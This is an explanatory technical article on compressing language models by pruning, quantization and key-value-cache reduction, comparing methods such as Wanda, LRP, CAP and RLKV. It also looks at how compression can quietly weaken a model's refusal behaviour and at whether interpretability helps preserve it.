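# Using interpretability to compress language models without losing safety behaviour

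## Compression, interpretability and the behaviour at risk

Model compression makes a trained language model smaller or reduces the computation it needs, while keeping most of its abilities. Interpretability research studies which parts of a model respond to which inputs, and which parts a given output depends on. Knowing what each part does could help researchers identify which parts can be removed, stored less precisely or skipped. But developers also train language models to behave safely, for instance by refusing to help with fraud, and compression changes the same numbers that store the effects of this training. A compressed model can therefore stay fluent and well informed but answer requests that the original refused.

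### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they differ from prompt to prompt. The simplest building block, a linear layer, multiplies a matrix of weights W by activations X to get Y = WX. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

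Most current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). For each token, a long list of numbers called the residual stream passes through the stack, and every layer adds to it. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a layer's update to the stream x as two sums: x′ = x + attention(x) and x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

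Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it becomes active, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream. The MLP accounts for most of a layer's size. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) attributes about 407 of the 470 megabytes in each layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B to the MLP.

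### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads, channels or layers. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero. Both kinds of pruning give each weight or component an importance score, which estimates how much the output would change without it, and remove those with the lowest scores.

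Pruning without retraining stops being useful once roughly half of a model's weights are removed. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the perplexity of pruned models, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of text (lower is better). For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the better of the paper's two unstructured pruning methods raised perplexity from 5.47 to 6.88 at 50% sparsity, 10.4 at 60% and 68.8 at 70%.

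Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. The usual rule is Q(x) = s · round((x − z)/s) + z, where s is the spacing between permitted values and z shifts the grid. Four bits allow sixteen values. With s = 0.1 and z = 0, a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4, as does nearly every other weight between 0.35 and 0.45. Some methods also round the activations, which is harder because activations cover a wide range and vary with the prompt (*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, 2026).

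Distillation, the remaining common route, trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce what a larger "teacher" does (*Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, 2026). This requires a training run, whereas pruning and quantization can work on a finished model, often quickly. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that one existing quantization method takes about 22 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on a single data-centre processor.

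Most methods achieve that speed by running a small calibration set through the model and measuring what matters there, instead of testing the model on every kind of input it might receive. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe this set as unlabelled examples used to generate activations, and found that the choice of examples changes the results substantially. A typical set is tiny. For example, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 262,000 tokens in total.

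Pruning is more sensitive than quantization to the choice of calibration text. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024), the gap in accuracy between the best and worst calibration text for the model Gemma 2B was 7.5 points with the pruning method SparseGPT and 3.2 points with another, Wanda. The gap was 2.0 points with the quantization method GPTQ and 0.6 points with another, AWQ.

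### Why a smaller file is not always a faster model

Compression can save memory (the bytes that the model and its working data occupy), compute (the arithmetic per token) or latency (the time a user waits). A method may save one of these and not the others, mainly because a model answers in two phases. It processes the whole prompt at once during prefill, then produces one token at a time during decoding. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the speed of arithmetic limits prefill, because prefill reuses each weight many times, whereas decoding for a single user fetches every weight from memory for each token and uses it only once. Most of the arithmetic units sit idle during decoding, so reducing the arithmetic gains little.

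When a model decodes for a single user, the time per token is at least the number of bytes to fetch divided by the memory bandwidth. Qwen-2.5-7B occupies 15.2 gigabytes, and an L4, a modest Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), can read 300 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least about 51 milliseconds. Chen measured 62 milliseconds, close to this limit. An H100 has eleven times the bandwidth, but the same model used only 27% of it, partly because the overhead of launching many small operations does not shrink when the memory gets faster.

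By the same logic, 4-bit weights should make decoding nearly four times as fast. Chen found that the speed-up on the L4 depended almost entirely on the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out the multiplication. Three 4-bit versions took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 milliseconds per token, making them 1.05, 1.38 and 3.59 times as fast as the 16-bit original, although all three formats should reduce weight traffic by about the same amount.

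Memory also has to hold the key-value cache, which stores a model's attention data for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute it. For Mistral-7B, another open model, an 8,192-token conversation needs 1.07 gigabytes of cache, compared with 14.5 gigabytes for the weights. But a server can share the weights among users and not the cache, as *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) points out. With fourteen such conversations, the caches take up more memory than the weights, and quantizing the weights doesn't make the caches smaller.

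Unstructured pruning is the hardest form of compression to turn into a speedup. A zero in an ordinary matrix takes as many bits as any other number, and the GPU still multiplies by it. To gain anything, software has to store only the remaining weights and their positions. If each 16-bit weight needs a 16-bit position, a matrix with half its weights removed takes as much memory as the full one. Lu and colleagues report that at around 50% sparsity no earlier GPU kernel beat ordinary dense multiplication, so pruning made the model slower. *Celty* (2026), however, describes modest gains at moderate sparsity.

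Lu and colleagues' kernel does beat dense multiplication on an H100 in decoding, but it is still slower in prefill, and removing half the weights of a 30-billion-weight model cut peak memory by only about 21%. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes another approach, which loads the weights in compressed form and then rebuilds the full matrix, zeros included, on the chip. This reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic. Speed-ups can be larger on ordinary processors (CPUs), where *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports a roughly fourfold gain at 90% sparsity. But the pruned Llama model above failed at a much lower sparsity, so a developer would have to retrain the model to reach 90%.

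One compromise is 2:4 sparsity, which leaves at most two non-zero weights in every four consecutive ones. Recent Nvidia chips have circuits for this pattern that nearly double throughput. The pattern reduces quality because the method can no longer remove the least useful weights wherever they are. In the Llama comparison, perplexity at 50% sparsity was 11.3 with the pattern and 6.88 without it. Structured pruning avoids the need to skip zeros, because deleting a neuron leaves a smaller ordinary matrix that any hardware can run. But it is also the coarsest method, since deleting a neuron usually removes some useful weights.

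### Tools for looking inside

Ablation is the most direct way to find out whether a component matters. A researcher switches the component off, by replacing its output with zero or with its average value, and observes what changes. Testing every component this way takes a lot of compute, because each one needs its own run and Qwen-2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons.

Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among a model's inputs or internal parts, usually with far less computation than removing the parts one at a time. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a component changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the component's current value estimates the effect of removing it, and one forward and one backward pass through the model produce this estimate for every component. The estimate is inexact because the gradient describes slight changes, and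 removing a component is not a slight change. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, in proportion to what each connection contributed. These methods closely resemble the importance scores used in pruning, so the line between "interpretability" and "simpler methods" is less sharp than the names suggest.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a particular behaviour. A standard test case is completing a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the model must supply "Anna". Hatefi and colleagues look for the circuit by removing the components that score lowest on such sentences, as long as the model performs the task above a set threshold.

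A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, such as harmful intent in a request. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses probes to find where a model holds a given piece of information. However, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that this evidence is correlational, since a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

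Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the overlap. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang and colleagues, in which nearly every entry is zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original list from the few active entries. Researchers then try to work out what each entry, or feature, represents. The reconstruction is never perfect, so an SAE may misrepresent the model in places, and training one for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute.

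Researchers can compute the refusal direction without an extra network. They take the model's average activation on harmful requests at a chosen layer and subtract its average activation on harmless ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new request whose activations lie far along it resembles the harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction accounts for refusal.

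### The behaviour at risk

Safety behaviour here means whatever a safeguard relies on the model to do: refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully, avoid biased answers, and obey restrictions set by its operator (such as the business that deploys it). It also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. This measure can mislead on its own because a model that declines everything scores perfectly, so testers also check for over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests.

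These behaviours are easy to lose without noticing, partly because they appear on rare inputs. Suppose that one request in a thousand calls for a refusal, and that compression cuts the refusal rate on those requests from 90% to 45%. That halves the safeguard but changes an average over all requests by less than 0.05 percentage points.

The calibration set makes this worse. Quantization methods typically minimise the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed layers, ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖², where X comes from the calibration text. Wee and colleagues used the common choice, 128 samples from a collection of Wikipedia articles. Such articles contain hardly any requests for help with a crime, let alone refusals, so losing the ability to refuse would barely affect the measured error. Pruning has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the data do not elicit a behaviour,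 the components responsible for it stay dormant and appear useless.

The calibration text can be broader. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of Llama-2-chat separately on refusals and on ordinary instructions, and traced the safeguards to about 3% of the weights.

Developers tend to check a compressed model with perplexity and multiple-choice questions, and those scores can hide large losses even in ordinary skills. In *UniComp* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B kept about 84% of its knowledge score after pruning with Wanda but only 40% of its reasoning score. For safety losses, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) defines a hidden-danger case as a compressed model whose quality stays within 2 percentage points of the original, or improves, while its refusal rate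 falls by at least 10 points. Nine of the study's 51 combinations of model and format met this definition.

### Two questions that can have different answers

Whether interpretability helps with compression depends on whether understanding a model's internals gives savings that cheaper methods do not, and whether an operator can get those savings without losing safety behaviour.

Experiments by Hatefi and colleagues give good reason to judge a method's explanatory value separately from its usefulness for compression. At 50% sparsity on Llama-2-7B, Wanda, which needs only a forward pass, left the model with a perplexity of 6.94 and a mean accuracy of 55.9%. LRP, the more explanatory method, gave 7.14 and 54.7%. LRP did better than Wanda when it was given more text, but with the same amount of text its greater explanatory power did not improve compression. LRP was better at finding the parts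 of a model behind one specific behaviour. Removing about 100 neurons that it identified in a small model made toxic responses milder without worsening perplexity.

So even if interpretability doesn't help make models smaller, it could still be the best way to predict what a cut will break. But an importance score that takes little compute, calculated on calibration text that includes some refusals, might protect the safeguards well enough without anyone understanding how they work.

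## Choosing which weights to prune

The simplest importance score is the weight's absolute value. More elaborate scores add how active the weight's input is, how strongly the model's output responds to the weight, or how the output changes when a whole component is removed. If interpretability helps with compression, these scores should identify better candidates for removal than absolute value alone, by enough to justify the extra computation.

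### Magnitude and Wanda

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute value, |W_ij|, where W_ij connects input j to output i. It doesn't require calibration text or running the model. It worked well on smaller networks, but it fails badly on many language models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the smallest 20% of the weights in OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, raised its perplexity from about 10 to about 9,000.

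They put this down to a few activations that are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight attached to one of these inputs can contribute more to the output than a large weight attached to a quiet input. Their method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

The second factor is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the calibration tokens. One forward pass over the calibration text provides every norm, and the remaining arithmetic took about half a second for a 7-billion-weight model. With Wanda, OPT-13B had a perplexity of 10.07 at 20% sparsity and 11.42 at 50%.

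A made-up output with four inputs shows how the two scores differ, and what both can miss.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Input norm on ordinary text | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Wanda score on ordinary text | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Input norm on harmful requests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Wanda score on harmful requests | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

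If a developer prunes half of these weights, magnitude pruning keeps weights 1 and 2, while Wanda calibrated on ordinary text keeps weights 2 and 3. Wanda's selection is better for ordinary text because weight 1 is large but its input is close to zero. But both methods remove weight 4, which matters most on harmful requests.

Adding a few harmful requests to the calibration set would not keep weight 4 from being pruned. If the norms in the table are typical per-token sizes and one calibration sample in 128 is a harmful request, weight 4's score on the mixed text is about 0.05, still the lowest of the four. Its score passes weight 3's only when harmful requests make up about a tenth of the text.

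### Scores that depend on the output

Wanda measures how much a weight contributes to its own layer, whether or not that contribution affects what the model finally writes. SNIP adds the missing part with a gradient:

S_ij = |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the calibration text. The formula applies the gradient-based attribution estimate to single weights, and computing it requires both a forward and a backward pass. The idea is older than language models. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) traces importance scores back to Optimal Brain Damage, which used the second derivative of the loss, and notes that SNIP's inventors applied their score to networks before training.

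Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward from the output, but it divides up a fixed quantity called relevance. Let a_j be the activation of input j, so that the weight contributes z_ij = W_ij · a_j to output i, and let z_i be the sum of all the contributions to that output. If output i has relevance R_i, the share that passes back through the weight is

R_(j←i) = (z_ij / z_i) · R_i

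This share is the weight's score. An input's relevance is the sum of the shares that reach it, and the procedure repeats one layer down.

In the four-weight example, activations of 0.1, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.2 give contributions of 0.09, −0.40, 0.20 and 0.01, which add up to −0.10. If the output's relevance is 1, the shares are −0.9, 4.0, −2.0 and −0.1. They add up to the output's relevance, but some are large because the contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions cancelled exactly, the denominator would be zero, so Hatefi and colleagues add a tiny constant to it.

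If we ignore signs, these shares rank the four weights in the same order as Wanda, because for a single token and a single output, Wanda, SNIP and LRP all equal |W_ij · a_j| times a factor that is the same for every weight feeding that output. The rankings can differ only when a method combines many tokens or compares weights that feed different outputs. SNIP and LRP then count the tokens and outputs that affected the prediction more heavily. But unlike Wanda, which adds up squared terms, they add up positive and negative terms that can cancel, which probably makes them noisier when there is little calibration text.

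### Removing whole components

Ablation measures the effect of a removal directly instead of estimating it. For an attention head h, the score is

Δ(h) = average of [L(model without h) − L(model)]

where the average runs over the calibration samples. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so scoring them all takes about 1,024 times as many forward passes as Wanda needs on the same text.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative MLPs ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. In *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the compute needed to score these experts. Ablating the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B one at a time took 130 GPU-hours, while a gradient estimate, which scores every expert in a layer with one backward pass, took 5.2 GPU-hours.

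Their experiments also show why a developer might spend compute on ablation. How often a model used an expert was a poor predictor of how much the loss rose without it, and removing some frequently used experts even lowered the loss. But ablating a whole expert doesn't show how much of it a developer could safely cut. In some experts, nearly 40% of the internal channels carried almost no information by the group's channel score, and a very important expert could rely on only a small fraction of its channels.

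Ablation can also mislead when components back each other up. The best-known case comes from the indirect-object task, the name-completion test with Anna and Tom. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the circuit of 26 heads that earlier researchers found for this task in the small model GPT-2. Some heads copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads compensate when those fail. Removing one copying head may therefore do little harm, even though the intact model relies on it. A developer who tested heads one at a time, then removed all those that seemed harmless to remove, could lose both the copying heads and their backups.

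### Wanda against LRP

Wanda's narrow win over LRP on Llama-2-7B comes from a larger test by Hatefi and colleagues. They pruned three Llama models to 50% sparsity without retraining, removing the same share of the weights feeding each output. Wanda and LRP both used three random sets of 128 calibration samples. The table gives perplexity first, then mean accuracy over seven tasks.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP |
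|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 / 48.74% | 24.42 / 41.38% | 11.52 / 45.46% | 11.85 / 44.71% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.48 / 59.67% | 16.13 / 51.26% | 6.94 / 55.92% | 7.14 / 54.72% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 / 63.91% | 206.82 / 38.77% | 9.86 / 57.07% | 9.82 / 55.18% |

Wanda was more accurate than LRP on all three models. LRP's perplexity on Llama-3-8B was slightly lower, but that difference is within the variation between calibration sets, while its 1.9-point deficit in accuracy is well outside it. Both methods were far better than magnitude pruning, so measuring activations clearly helps, but tracing their effect through to the output brought no further gain here.

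With 8,192 samples instead of 128, LRP brought TinyLlama's perplexity down to 11.35, below the 11.52 that Wanda reached with 128. The group could not run Wanda on more than 1,024 samples because its official code ran out of memory, but more samples would probably not have helped. On Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 6.45 from Wanda with both 16 and 2,048 samples.

The gain of 0.17 took much more computation. Hatefi and colleagues report that LRP on TinyLlama needs about 5 seconds and 60 gigabytes of GPU memory per sample, compared with 1 second and 5 gigabytes for Wanda. At those rates, LRP with 8,192 samples takes more than 11 hours and Wanda with 128 takes about 2 minutes. Sun and colleagues used a similar amount of time, 12 hours on one GPU, to lightly retrain a LLaMA-7B model pruned to 50% with Wanda, and its perplexity fell from 7.26 to 6.84. Retraining looks like the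 better use of the time, although the two gains aren't strictly comparable because the models differ.

LRP did better at isolating a circuit. Hatefi and colleagues tested this on OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, using six sets of 128 sentences from the indirect-object task. LRP could remove more MLP weights than Wanda or a plain gradient score before the model failed at the task, and it also did best at removing whole neurons. No method did well at removing whole attention heads.

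The way the group ranked the weights helps explain the reversal. Wanda worked best when they compared only weights feeding the same output, and LRP worked best when they compared weights across the whole model. LRP mainly adds to Wanda an estimate of how much each output matters. Comparing weights within one output discards most of that information, but finding a circuit depends on it. Still, this result comes from one artificial task in a very small model.

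A circuit can also serve as a compressed model if the operator needs the model for only one task. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) scored neurons by their attribution on a chosen task and removed the lowest-scoring ones in each layer, without training. It reported better results than other pruning methods in most cases. But users can send a single-purpose model any request, and text from one task is even less likely than web text to contain requests the model should refuse.

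### Causal attribution pruning

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that ablation improves compression. Causal attribution pruning (CAP) switches off each attention head in turn and measures how much the loss rises on reasoning problems. It converts this rise into a multiplier I, from 1 for the least important head to 10 for the most important, and scores each weight in the head as |W| · I. MLP weights don't belong to any head, so they get the average multiplier of the heads in their layer. CAP then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model.

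The paper reports a relative gain of up to 61% over Wanda, measured at 20% sparsity on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The absolute scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are less clear-cut. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Sparsity and method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
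|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
| 10%, Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.37 |
| 10%, CAP | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.44 |
| 20%, Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.70 |
| 20%, CAP | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.57 |
| 50%, Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| 50%, CAP | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |

Across Llama-3 and a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, CAP did better than Wanda in nine of the twelve comparisons at 10% and 20% sparsity. It led by more than 3 percentage points in only three of them, all on Llama-3. On Mistral, the two methods never differed by more than 1.5 points. The experiments used a single fixed seed and the paper gives no measure of variation, so the small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

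Some of the large differences are doubtful too. Llama-3's GSM8K score rose from 59.5% to 72.1% when Wanda removed twice as many weights. Mistral's ARC-Challenge score under Wanda was 34.0% at 10% sparsity and 44.7% at 50%. Removing more weights is unlikely to have improved the models' reasoning. The scores more likely rose because the scoring uses only the last line of each response and requires a strict format. This would also explain why CAP scored 6.9% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets about half right. So the 61% gain could partly reflect how often each model wrote its answer in the required format.

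The Wanda baseline in CAP's experiments also looks weak. At 50% sparsity, it left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a perplexity of 55.6, whereas Hatefi and colleagues got 9.86 with Wanda on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The different model version and calibration text may account for part of the gap. But even at 10% sparsity, Wanda raised the perplexity from 6.23 to 8.37 in CAP's experiments, while Sun and colleagues saw no increase at that level on OPT-13B or Pythia-12B.

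A simpler explanation for CAP's collapse at 50% sparsity is that it gives every weight in a given MLP the same multiplier. Within an MLP it therefore ranks weights by magnitude alone, and MLPs hold most of the model's weights. Llama-3-8B also collapsed under magnitude pruning in experiments by Hatefi and colleagues. Sheth and colleagues blame the coarse treatment of MLPs and recommend CAP only for 10–30% sparsity. Mistral held up much better at 50%, where CAP beat Wanda on all three tasks (for example, 27.3% against 11.5% on GSM8K) but had slightly worse perplexity.

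Even if CAP clearly outperformed Wanda, that would not show that the ablations were responsible, because CAP also ranks weights across the whole model and leaves out the size of the inputs. The obvious control is to set every multiplier to 1, which turns CAP into plain magnitude pruning. Sheth and colleagues list magnitude pruning among the baselines they have yet to compare.

### Cheaper ways to prune better

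Changing which weights are compared with each other can matter more than any explanation of what they do. When Sun and colleagues ranked the weights of LLaMA-7B by magnitude within each layer and removed half, perplexity was 17.29. When they ranked weights only against others leaving the same input, it was 8.86. Neither method used calibration text. Grouping by input keeps a fixed share of the weights on every input, including the few very active ones. Wanda, which groups weights by output, reached 7.26. Grouping by input alone therefore achieved more than four-fifths of Wanda's improvement over ordinary magnitude pruning.

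Adding gradients to Wanda's score helps, but replacing the score with them works poorly. Sun and colleagues tried SNIP on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity and got a perplexity of 231, which fell to 102 after a day of fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that training has already pushed the average gradient towards zero, leaving mostly noise. *TriSP* (2026) reports that GBLM-Pruner, which adds a gradient term to Wanda's score, beat Wanda on Llama-2-7B at the same sparsity. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) credits another variant, Wanda++, with up to 32% better perplexity than Wanda. Wanda++ computes gradients within one block of the model at a time and prunes a 7-billion-weight model in under 10 minutes on an H100.

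SparseGPT accounts for correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. If the inputs are uncorrelated, its score reduces to the square of Wanda's, which gives the same ranking. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, SparseGPT reached a perplexity of 7.22 against Wanda's 7.26, but computing its scores took 203 seconds, compared with half a second for Wanda. SparseGPT's advantage appears at high sparsity, where neither method leaves a usable small model. At 80%, the same model's perplexity was about 200 with SparseGPT and about 5,000 with Wanda.

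A developer also has to decide how much to prune in each part of the model. Knowing what the parts do could help, since some tolerate far more pruning than others. *QK-Wanda* (2026) pruned only the query and key matrices, which determine where each attention head looks, in three models with 70 billion or more weights. With ordinary Wanda, mean accuracy barely changed between 30% and 50% sparsity in these matrices, and the largest drop was about half a point. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) tried a schedule based on an interpretability measurement, with 20% sparsity in the early layers rising to 60% from the middle of the model onward. But simpler measurements can also set such a schedule. OWL, an earlier method, counts the unusually large activations in each layer.

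Interpretability tools can also be used to evaluate a model after pruning, and so far they have favoured the same method as tests that need less compute, such as perplexity. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to check how well the features inside several models survived, and found that SparseGPT preserved them best, followed by Wanda and then magnitude pruning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many SAE features as magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, but magnitude pruning also does worse on perplexity.

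The same paper did find that rare features survived pruning more often than frequent ones, a result that perplexity would not have shown. This is mildly encouraging for safeguards, which also depend on rare inputs, and suggests that the loss of weight 4 in the example may not be typical. But a model can keep a feature that responds to harmful requests and still lose the weights that turn this response into a refusal.

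### The dispute over practical value

Researchers disagree about whether results like these should count against interpretability. Stephen Casper, in his writing on interpretability for engineers, judges the field by whether its tools beat simple baselines on engineering tasks. Neel Nanda and colleagues take a similar view, which they call pragmatic interpretability. Others value an accurate account of how a model works for its own sake, or because it may later serve purposes that nobody can benchmark yet.

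By the engineering standard, the results so far don't justify using interpretability for general-purpose pruning. LRP performed worse than Wanda when both used the same amount of calibration text, and it needed hundreds of times as much computation to do slightly better on one small model. CAP has a large advantage in only a few cells of its results table, and the other entries are hard to believe. The methods that do seem to improve on Wanda use gradients to correct a local score, which doesn't require interpreting the model.

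But finding the weights behind a particular behaviour is an engineering task too, and LRP beat the simple baselines at it. Hatefi and colleagues found this in the name-completion task and again when they removed neurons linked to toxic responses. So by the engineering standard, Wanda is better for shrinking a model overall and LRP is better for locating a behaviour, at least in a 125-million-weight model.

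Sparsity can also be used to make models easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then prune further to isolate the circuit for a simple task. Many of the neurons in these circuits correspond to recognisable concepts. The resulting models are less capable, and the group has had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The work doesn't aim to reduce the compute needed to run models, so worse perplexity than Wanda wouldn't count against it. But it also doesn't support the claim that understanding a model makes it easier to compress.

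Interpretability has a clear advantage only when a developer doesn't know which behaviours the calibration text should cover. In the four-weight example, someone who knew that the fourth input responds to harmful requests would have kept weight 4, whatever its score on ordinary text. But running Wanda on harmful requests, which takes one more forward pass, would also have shown that the weight was important. None of these pruning comparisons measured whether interpretability helps preserve behaviours that the developer didn't think to test.

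## Saving memory by knowing what attention heads do

Knowing what a component does has so far helped little with pruning weights. Attention heads are the best example of this knowledge helping with compression, because it directly saves memory. Many heads give nearly all their attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so a model can delete most of what it stores for those heads.

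### The size of the cache

For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The weight it gives each token so far depends on how well that token's key matches the newest query, and the values are what it mixes together:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns matches into weights that add up to 1. Each step reuses the earlier keys and values but not the earlier queries, so the key-value cache stores only keys and values.

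Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key or value contains 128 numbers. (Four attention heads share each key-value head, so the cache covers 256 heads and not 1,024.) At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A context of 100,000 tokens needs about 13.1 gigabytes, not much less than the model's 16 gigabytes of weights. If half the heads keep only 1,000 tokens each, their share falls from 6.55 gigabytes to 0.07, and the whole cache shrinks to about 6.6 gigabytes.

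### From attention sinks to retrieval heads

In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues observed that language models give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and called these tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the sinks and a sliding window of recent tokens and deletes everything in between.

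Other methods use attention scores to choose which tokens to evict. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, describe two common ones: H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the last few tokens of the prompt attend to most. But *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) found that all the policies it tested failed unless they protected a few particular tokens, namely the sinks and those that mark where instructions and questions begin. Without that protection, the best F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) was 0.038, compared with 0.315 for the full cache.

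With StreamingLLM, the model loses any fact in the middle of a long document. Wu and colleagues then found that a small number of "retrieval heads" are mostly responsible for fetching facts from far back. DuoAttention (Xiao and others, 2024) combined the two findings by keeping the full cache for retrieval heads and only sinks and recent tokens for all the others. It finds the retrieval heads by learning which heads need the full cache for the model's output to stay the same on an artificial recall task (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*).

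### RLKV: finding the heads that reasoning needs

Reasoning models write many steps before they answer, so much of their cache holds text they generated. Du and colleagues found that DuoAttention worked fairly well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but much worse on a reasoning version of the same model. The evidence is mixed, since *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) found a reasoning version of Llama more robust to cache compression than the ordinary one. Du and colleagues designed their own method, RLKV, first released in October 2025, to find the heads that reasoning depends on.

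RLKV gives each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of its output:

output = α · (full attention) + (1 − α) · (attention to sinks and recent tokens only)

The model's weights stay fixed, so the group trains only 256 gate values for Llama, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts each mathematics problem four times, and training moves the gates towards settings that produced correct answers. A penalty on the average gate value pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate should stay high only if closing it would make the model answer fewer problems correctly.

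This training collapses easily. As the gates close, the model solves fewer problems and the reward becomes rare, but the penalty stays constant and closes the gates further. The group prevented this by training on 3,000 problems the model could already solve and reducing the penalty as the success rate fell. After training, the heads with the highest gates keep their full cache, and the others keep only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64.

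Du and colleagues measured speed and accuracy together on Math500, a set of math problems, using the reasoning version of Llama on one A100 GPU.

| Share of heads compressed | Accuracy | Requests at once | Speed-up | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 150 | 1.00× | – |
| 20% | 78.6% | 200 | 1.19× | 1.24× |
| 40% | 79.6% | 250 | 1.56× | 1.64× |
| 50% | 77.6% | 300 | 1.80× | 1.95× |
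| 60% | 73.8% | 375 | 2.06× | 2.40× |

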